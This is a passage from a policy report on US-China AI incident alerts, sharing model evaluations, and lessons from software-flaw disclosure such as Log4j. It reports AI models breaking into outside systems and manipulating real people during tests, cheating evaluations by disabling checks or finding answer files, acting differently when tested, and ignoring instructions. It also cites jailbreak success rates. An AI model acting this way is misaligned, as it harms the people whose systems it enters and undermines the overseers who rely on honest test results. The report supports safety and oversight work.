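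Yuyuan Tantian quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney as saying that the state could move first, building trust and a framework while the federal government goes more slowly. California has a reporting system and most of the leading American developers. But a state cannot run a national-security hotline, and the reporting system's 15-day deadline would be too long for one.

### The 2026 break-ins under two thresholds

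Several models got into real systems or influenced real people during tests in 2026. Whether the US and China would have had to tell each other about these incidents depends on the reporting threshold they choose.

Under a *narrow* threshold, a state would have to report an incident only if one of its models had affected, or could soon affect, the other country in a way that might threaten national security. This is close to how Bessent described the idea in September. Under a *broad* threshold, a state would have to report any incident, in any country, in which one of its models entered an outside system or manipulated outsiders without permission. The table applies both thresholds to the cases that companies and testers have made public.

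| Case | Narrow threshold | Broad threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June | No, since China was not affected | Yes |
| About 700 OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face in July | Probably not, unless they could alter files that Chinese users download | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests | Probably not in most cases, but possibly where a model put malicious software in a public repository | Yes |
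| An Anthropic model in a British test invents identities and asks real people to approve malicious code | Only if the code was likely to reach China | Yes, as manipulation |
| Moonshot's Kimi-K3 acts outside the intended scope of a test | No, on the public evidence | Only if it reached an outside system or person |

The Australian case looks minor under either threshold. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached records about individual patients. But an investigator could establish this only afterwards, and a warning delayed until then would be of little use.

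The malicious software is a harder case. According to Anthropic, testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anyone can install software from a public repository, so a developer in China could have installed this software. Under the narrow threshold, the United States would have had to work out within hours whether anyone in China was likely to install it, and whether that would threaten national security.

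In a year with several serious break-ins, the narrow threshold might have produced one or two notifications, or none, which is too few for either side to learn whether the channel worked. The broad threshold would have produced several, nearly all of them from the United States. Outsiders cannot tell whether American companies had more accidents or disclosed more of them. Washington would be unlikely to accept a rule under which it kept reporting incidents while Beijing reported few.

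The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow suggests another approach, because it covers unexplained events as well as harmful ones. The United States and China could agree to warn each other when a model has escaped and its developer does not know where it is, or when the other side could mistake the model's actions for an attack. That would have covered the first hours of the July break-out if OpenAI had noticed in time, and probably the malicious software too. A developer can usually tell that it has lost track of a model sooner than it can measure the damage. Less urgent cases could go into a periodic written summary, which would also give staff on both sides practice.

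### Rivalry around the talks

Some Americans oppose the talks because they think anything that slows AI development helps China catch up. Sedensky describes this as Trump's position. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. A sceptic could add that American companies have more incidents to describe, so China would learn more from the exchange.

This argument is stronger against detailed reports than against alerts. Telling Beijing that a model has escaped and may have reached Chinese networks does not slow any American laboratory and reveals little about how to build a better model. The talks did not soften American policy on chips either. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm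 Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that there had been few Chinese orders for it.

The opposite complaint is that the talks achieve nothing. Harjani thinks both countries could easily agree on a notification system, but he doubts they will use it effectively and expects little change in how hard their companies compete. The record so far supports him. The Geneva meeting of 2024 led to no lasting arrangement, and Trump's minimum guardrails have no content. Still, a channel for warnings costs little to run, and it need not reduce competition to be worth having, just as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was useful even though it did nothing to end the arms race.

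Mutual accusations could do more damage. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their outputs, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Bessent has since described Chinese models as "dangerous" and said attackers were using them against computer systems. A Chinese company that reported an accident through its government would be giving evidence to a country that already accuses it of theft. An American company might suspect Beijing would use its report to improve Chinese cyberattacks.

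China also has complaints. On 16 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether America's new supply-chain agreement with nine countries would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She added that the two sides were still in contact about the meeting. It went ahead three days later despite the supply-chain agreement and the chip rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and still had a tariff deal to finish.

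## Sharing the results of AI model evaluations

Test results could warn governments earlier than an incident channel, which reports things that have already gone wrong. Ideally, the warning would come before a company releases a dangerous model. Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China also planned to compare how they test advanced models. American officials have been testing Chinese models since 2025, without waiting for an agreement. They can do this because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download.

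### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation has four main parts: a set of tasks, access to a model, the instructions and tools the model gets, and a way of scoring its work. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. One of the hacking tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) worked like this:

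1. The testers took 285 difficult exercises from a university's cybersecurity platform. In exercises of this kind, the model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
2. They downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own users.
3. They connected the model to standard software that let it use tools and see the results. It had a budget of about a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each exercise.
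4. They counted the exercises it completed, which came to 39 per cent.

Unlike a barometer reading, a score of 39 per cent has no fixed meaning, because changing any of the four parts can change the score. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming test, tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI thinks this is probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets.

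Scores can shift even when the same organisation repeats a test. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's July report. About two weeks later it scored 24 per cent in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The second report does not explain the difference.

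The number of attempts matters too. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack exercises "at least once", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If a model has a probability p of completing an exercise on each attempt, its probability of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts is

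1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, a tester who allows ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of recording at least one success, compared with 10 per cent for a tester who allows only one.

The results of small tests also depend heavily on chance. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

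A high score may also come from cheating. Models have searched for answers online, disabled the checks they were failing and found solution files testers had left within reach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, lists these among the problems testers should expect. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 got some of its correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Unlike air pressure, which doesn't change because someone is measuring it, some models also behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test.

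Using identical conditions everywhere would not fully solve the problem. NAAIMES advises testers to always score models the same way, but to choose prompts and settings to suit the test's purpose. A prompt that works well for one model may make another look weaker than it is. Testers who want to measure each model's full ability therefore have to adjust the conditions for each one, which makes the results harder to compare.

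Weather services handle differences between instruments by checking them against a standard, and AI testers can do something similar. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly. This can reveal a faulty set-up, but a tester in another country would still need to know the model version, prompts, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rules to interpret the other results. An AI evaluation also takes much more space to report than a temperature, which the WMO's weather code fits into five digits. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 runs to 21 pages.

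### The institutes' network

Governments that are mostly on friendly terms have been working on these problems together. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government-backed bodies that test advanced models. After a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. China is not among the members, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

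The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has held three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, it tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), and examined how differences in method affected the results. In the second, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

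The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

Singapore led one half, which tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. It used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated the tasks, and people in each country checked the verdicts of two AI models used as judges. The agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks. But the judges disagreed with the human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Errors that large can easily hide a real difference between two models or suggest one that doesn't exist.

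The United Kingdom led the other half, on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU first ran the same two sets of exercises with the same settings. Each group then changed different settings. One model became less accurate when testers raised its temperature, which makes output more random, while the other was largely unaffected. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated the agents' abilities.

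The exercise covered only two models and a few variations, so its findings may not apply to stronger models. Although the participants were on friendly terms, they were more interested in the testing methods than the scores, and they did not name the models.

The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026. It covers only tests that a computer can mark, and leaves out most of what a government would need to know about a dangerous model. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do something they could not do before. The members plan to work on agents next.

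### Tests across the divide

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, began publishing tests of Chinese models in September 2025 with three from DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the programming and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also reports that, when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

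That December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40 per cent on a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but scored almost the same as GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with several American models, including GPT-5.5.

| Test | Subject | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
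|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School mathematics | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% |

The American model's lead is much larger on the two tests with private questions than on most of the public ones. DeepSeek V4 may have seen some of the public questions in training. But the lead is just as large on the hacking test, whose questions are public, so DeepSeek V4 may instead be weaker at certain kinds of work.

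CAISI combines such scores using a method from the study of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Not every model has to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough. On the scale CAISI uses to report abilities, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task should be about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance.

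CAISI concluded from these estimates that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose and reported itself, the gap was about two months.

The eight-month figure depends on which tests go into it. The formula gives each model a single ability score, but DeepSeek V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind in hacking, so a different mix of subjects would give a different gap. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not keep only those that made DeepSeek look bad, but it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were likely to do well. Outsiders also cannot inspect the private questions.

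The comparison of safeguards has another weakness. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's servers without any. Testing GLM-5.2 this way is reasonable for measuring the risk from people who download it, but Z.ai's own service might do better. CAISI warns that tests of the developer's service could give different results.

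Chinese officials also have reason to doubt the centre's neutrality. When it published its first DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said American AI dominated. Some of its tests are plainly political. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. But the centre also publishes findings that favour Chinese companies. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

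Testers in other countries can check some of this work by testing the same models. On 30 October 2026 Japan's AI safety institute published its own tests of GLM-5.3, the model that Irregular had examined. The institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular tested GLM-5.3's skill and, separately, its behaviour. In the behaviour tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, AsiaOne reports. Z.ai can read both sets of results and use them to improve its next model without needing an agreement to exchange information.

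Chinese institutions test Western models as well. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk assessment of leading American and Chinese models. It rated them green, yellow or red for dangers such as cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication, and gave none a red rating. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that worked with the laboratory on its approach to risk management, has since launched a public website that compares the risks of Chinese and Western models.

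But Chinese testers cannot test the best American models the way CAISI tested GLM-5.2. Those models are closed, so an outsider has to use the developer's service, with whatever filters and limits the developer chooses. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of American models with some of those safeguards switched off. Without such access, a Chinese tester may not know whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a filter blocked it.

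The United States can therefore learn much of what it wants to know about released Chinese models without giving anything in return, so it would gain less from a formal exchange. That could change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, which would put American testers in the same position as their Chinese counterparts. In July 2026, British and American testers could run only a limited set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it before publishing its weights. EconoTimes reports that China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, though its ministries say normal international exchange would continue.

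### Methods, tasks and results

Two blocs could share their testing methods, the test tasks, results on models already in use, or results on unreleased models. Each would bring different benefits and risks.

Evaluation methods are the easiest to share, because good testing practice helps both sides avoid mistakes and makes their results easier to compare. Much of it is already public. The main risk is that the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also make it more useful to an attacker. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute supports openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods. According to UK AISI, however, the Canadian institute would withhold successful ways of getting round safeguards and sensitive tasks involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

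Sharing the tasks would do more to make results comparable, but it could also ruin the test. If a developer trains a model on the questions, the model may simply remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a set of questions, and its developer obtains 30 per cent of the set. If the model gets every leaked question right and still solves 40 per cent of the others, its score rises to

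0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 per cent.

No one could tell from the score alone that the model had not improved. Tasks about weapons could also show an attacker what experts consider most dangerous.

Anyone who tests a closed model through the developer's service reveals their questions, because the questions go to the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing must protect the tester's questions as well as the company's model, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the questions. CAISI avoided this problem by testing GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but a government could not do this with a rival's closed models.

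The two governments could share some test questions and keep others secret. The network already advises testers to use one set of questions to adjust their methods and a separate set for the final score. They could exchange practice questions in the same format while each keeps its own final set. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on equally hard private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared set.

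Evaluation results for released models help other governments decide which models to use, and one country's results may expose errors in another's. Sharing results for an open-weight model reveals little, because anyone could run the tests. Results for a closed model could help attackers find weak safeguards until the developer fixes them. Neither bloc could bargain much with these results, since the United States already publishes many of its findings on Chinese models.

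Results on unreleased models would be more useful. A government that learned months in advance that a rival's model could find serious software flaws would have time to protect its own networks. But it would also learn how far ahead the rival was, and its own companies would learn that the ability was within reach and worth pursuing. In the repeated-sharing model, disclosing these results would put a government at a large disadvantage, and the other side would be slow to notice if it withheld them.

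Governments are careful about sharing this kind of information, even with allies. The British and American institutes have tested a model together before its release, as NIST notes. But Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two should withhold some categories of information from the rest of their network and decide on others case by case.

The companies are cautious too. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides findings from biological tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. It proposes sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will cause no harm. Few American companies would have that confidence about sharing with a Chinese ministry, so blocs warning each other might have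 to leave out the score and report only that a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold.

### The US plan to exchange testing practice

Bessent's plan concerns methods, the least risky of the four. He said the two governments intended to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He did not mention exchanging tasks or scores. The United States already publishes much of its practice. Its testing centre is inviting public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and Chinese researchers can download the draft.

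An exchange would be worth the trouble only if it offered more than these documents. The institutes' network learned its most useful lessons, such as those about the faulty test computers and lenient AI judges, by running tests together and reading the records of what the models had done. Officials who only described their procedures to each other would probably miss problems like these.

Choosing the American officials would also be awkward. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the obvious body to take part because it has the expertise. But its duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether its staff had come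 to improve safety tests or to collect material for their next report on Chinese models.

Some Americans openly value the talks for what they might reveal. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control official in Beijing, who said that talking to China helped Washington see China's successes and failures in AI and understand its vulnerabilities. She also spoke of being able to exploit them. Chinese officials can read her remarks too. An exchange may still be possible, since Beijing may hope to learn about American weaknesses in the same way. But these motives give both sides a reason to send people who know little about their country's unreleased models.

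The two governments could start with models that are already public. In 1977 American and Soviet crews launched weather rockets side by side to find out why their instruments gave different readings. American and Chinese testers could likewise run the same public tasks on GLM-5.2 and on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, first with identical settings and then with each side's usual methods. They would exchange the full records and try to explain any differences. Neither side would have to reveal private test questions or unreleased models, but each would learn something about how skilled the other's testers were.

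## Software flaws and dangerous AI capabilities

Someone who learns of a flaw in widely used software can protect their own computers or break into other people's. Findings about dangerous AI capabilities can also be used for protection or harm, but companies and governments have much more experience sharing information about software flaws with people they distrust.

### The Log4j flaw

Researchers who find a software flaw normally follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately and keep the flaw secret until the maker has a fix. The maker then publishes the fix and the flaw together, and users try to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

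In late 2021 a warning of this kind went from China to the United States. It concerned Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of products, and a feature from 2013 let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the work of American officials and industry experts, gives these dates:

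- **24 November:** A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j. The email described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code and included a proof of concept, which is sample code showing that an attack works.
- **5 and 6 December:** Apache's volunteers added a fix to Log4j's public code and labelled a test version.
- **9 December:** The engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese app WeChat, where a security company had posted a partly obscured picture of an attack.
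- **10 December:** Apache released the fix earlier than it had planned.
- **13 December:** Alibaba told China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about the flaw, according to the Chinese government.

The board thought the security company, or someone connected with it, might have worked out the flaw by studying the test version, but it could not confirm this. A fix shows where the flaw was, so even purely defensive information can help an attacker.

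Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Attackers still did less with the flaw than many experts had feared, and the warning from China had given Apache a two-week head start on the fix.

### China's two-day rule

Alibaba got into trouble in China for the order in which it told people about the flaw. On 22 December the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021) cites people close to the ministry, who said the company had not reported the flaw in time. Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was (Shen, *Apache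 Log4j bug*).

A new rule on software flaws had come into force in China that September. Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary by two Chinese lawyers, list its main requirements:

- A company that finds a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days.
- Researchers must not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they go through the maker and the authorities.
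- People and organisations that look for flaws must not give undisclosed ones to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

A company that refuses to comply can face a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, then about $77,000. DigitalEurope's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019), sent by industry associations in response to a draft, urged the ministry to follow the international standard for coordinated disclosure. The final rule still lets researchers warn the maker privately, but it also gives the state the details, probably before the flaw is fixed. If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, Chinese officials would have known about Log4j two weeks before the public fix.

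It isn't clear that the rule obliged Alibaba to do so. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, and Shen and the two lawyers say the rule only encourages companies to report flaws in other people's software. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) suggests the ministry may have relied on Alibaba's contract with the platform instead. The ministry published no explanation, and the Chinese government did not answer when the American board asked about the penalty. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer to report such flaws to the ministry even if the rule didn't require it.

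### Evidence that the reports reach hackers

Americans mainly worry that Chinese intelligence uses the reports to attack foreign computers. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where a report goes. The industry ministry must pass it to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency response centre. The centre shares information about flaws with partner organisations, which include an office of the Ministry of State Security and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. Cary told The Record that it was as if American companies had to report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, which then partnered with the CIA and the National Security Agency.

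This shows that Chinese intelligence officers can probably see the reports. It is harder to establish whether they use them in attacks, though the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states flatly that they do. The public evidence is stronger for an older database run by the Ministry of State Security. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found that the database was repeatedly late in publishing serious flaws, which suggested that the ministry was holding them back for its hackers. The ministry then removed the historical data from its website.

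Evidence about the 2021 rule is more circumstantial. Microsoft reported that Chinese groups used more previously unknown flaws in the following year and called the rule a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that one year of data does not establish a trend. They also found that a Chinese public database of flaws in industrial control systems published only ten in 2022, down from a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. They infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to the products' makers. Researchers may also have stopped sending flaws to a voluntary database once they had to report to a compulsory one.

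The Log4j case does not support the worry. The American board reviewed classified and public evidence and found no sign that China or any other state had used the flaw before 9 December. The only earlier activity it knew of looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own sample code. But the case is weak evidence of what happens when companies report on time, because Alibaba apparently told the ministry only after the fix was public.

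The rule could also help Chinese defenders. If Chinese security companies can read all the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can block attacks before a fix exists. American ones often learn of a flaw only when it becomes public or when they see someone using it against a customer.

The United States also keeps some software flaws secret for its own spying. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread using a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency. But American companies have no general duty to report the flaws they find to the government, so a foreign engineer who warns an American software maker has less reason to expect the warning to reach American spies.

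American policy has also reduced the flow of warnings. Cary and Del Rosso cite evidence that after the United States put Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, those companies reported far fewer flaws to foreign firms.

### Microsoft's response to the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft used to give selected security companies, including Chinese ones, details of flaws in its products before the public knew about them, so that they could prepare defences for their customers. In July 2025 hackers attacked organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The targets listed in Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* include US federal and state agencies, universities, energy companies and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

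Microsoft blamed Beijing for at least some of the attacks. Several experts suspected that one of Microsoft's partners had leaked the flaws, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. China denied involvement, according to Arise News' *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Access To Cyber Threat Program After SharePoint Hack*. Much of the public suspicion seems to have come from the timing, and hackers could have found the flaws another way.

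Microsoft looked into a possible leak and restricted the programme the same month. Its spokesman told Bloomberg that the limits applied to companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments" (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those companies still get a general written description of each flaw but no longer receive proof-of-concept code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

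Microsoft therefore did not need to prove that a particular partner had leaked anything. According to the lawyers, the Chinese rule only encourages a security company to report a flaw in Microsoft's software, but Alibaba had been in the same position with Log4j. The restriction also has a downside for Microsoft, since its customers in China depend partly on Chinese security companies.

### How much detail makes a warning dangerous

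Microsoft's decision assumes that a description is much less useful to an attacker than working code. Suppose a warning leaks on the day that defenders receive it. They need D days to fix the flaw, and an attacker needs A days to turn the leaked information into a working attack. The attacker then has a window of

max(0, D − A) days.

Cary and Del Rosso cite a finding by the security firm Mandiant that companies in 2018 and 2019 took about nine days to fix a flaw after learning of it. The table compares this with a slower fix, and the other figures are invented.

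| What leaks | Days to build an attack (A) | Window if the fix takes 9 days | Window if the fix takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare warning that a flaw exists | 40 | None | 20 days |
| A written description | 5 | 4 days | 55 days |
| A written description, to an attacker with a capable AI model | 1 | 8 days | 59 days |
| Working attack code | 0 | 9 days | 60 days |

Holding back the attack code cuts the window for attack by more than half if the fix is fast, but makes little difference if it is slow, and many users are slow to install fixes. The American board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or more. AI also makes holding back the code less useful, because a model that can write an attack from a description can replace the missing code.

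Keeping a flaw secret is also risky. Defenders who haven't been warned cannot start on a fix, and an attacker who finds the flaw independently can use it for as long as it stays secret.

### The four parts of a capability finding

Much like a warning about a software flaw, a finding about a dangerous AI capability can be split into four parts: that the capability exists, how severe it is, how testers drew it out of the model, and how to defend against it.

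Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can find and exploit serious flaws in a common type of network equipment.

| Part | How it helps a defender | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The ability exists | Gives a reason to check this equipment first | Suggests that similar models are worth trying |
| Severity, such as 30 successes in 100 attempts without expert help | Shows how urgent the work is | Shows whether an attack would be worth the cost |
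| How testers drew it out, including prompts and tools | Lets other developers check their own models | Provides a way to get the same ability, perhaps from a weaker model |
| Defence, such as settings that block the attacks | Protects the equipment directly | Hints at how to attack equipment without those settings |

The first and last parts help defenders most. The third is the riskiest, though other developers need some of it to check whether their own models have the same ability.

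The information that can be shared safely is different for a biological finding. If a model could guide beginners past a difficult step in growing a pathogen, the testers' records would contain its answers, which could themselves be dangerous instructions. A description of the finding's severity would also be sensitive if it identified the pathogen or the step. A government could act on much less detail, such as a statement that a named model gives beginners substantial help with a dangerous class of work.

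The defences are also slower. A company can fix a program in days, but preparing hospitals or developing a vaccine takes much longer, so D in the table may be months or years. Some measures are quicker. The developer can block certain requests, and companies that make genetic material to order can check their customers more carefully. The sender could recommend these customer checks without saying what the model had explained. A detailed list of requests to block would be riskier to share, like test questions about weapons.

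The likely attacker also differs. A government that already employs trained biologists learns little from a model that mainly helps beginners, so the main danger in sharing a biological finding is that the government passes it on or loses control of it. A government that receives a cyber finding may use it to attack. Rivals may therefore find it easier to exchange bare warnings about biological misuse by amateurs than detailed findings about hacking. This reasoning would not apply to a model that helped experts design new biological threats.

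Sharing only part of a finding is safer, but it makes the finding harder to believe. Apache could test the Alibaba engineer's claim because it came with sample code. If a rival sent a ministry only one sentence about a model's abilities, the ministry might wonder whether the rival was exaggerating to frighten it into slowing down.

### A framework for choosing what to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in AI safety research and notes that rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States gained from a lower risk of accidental explosions, and the early devices were simple enough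 that it could share this defence without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It might help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It might expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- Working together might give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door (a secret way in) in shared software.

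The case study is the United States and China, whose researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. Companies have cooperated too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a way of building AI models with many more layers. The two governments had cooperated much less by the time of the study, apart from their 2024 meeting in Geneva and their agreement on nuclear weapons that November.

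The framework assesses four areas of work against the four risks. The table summarises the results.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Usually unlikely | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, such as details of chips or data-centre security | Hidden back doors in the verification tools |
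| Shared protocols, such as incident definitions | Low | Minimal where both sides already know the subject | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little directly, though states may push standards that favour them |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and testing software | Possible if others reuse it | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what each side contributes | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
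| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability | High for hacking or weapons, lower for topics such as bias | Depends on how much access joint tests require |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they do not rule out the other two. Their discussion of evaluations shows why the third part of a finding is so sensitive. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some of their products, so a better way to test models also became a way to improve them.

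### Objections to the framework

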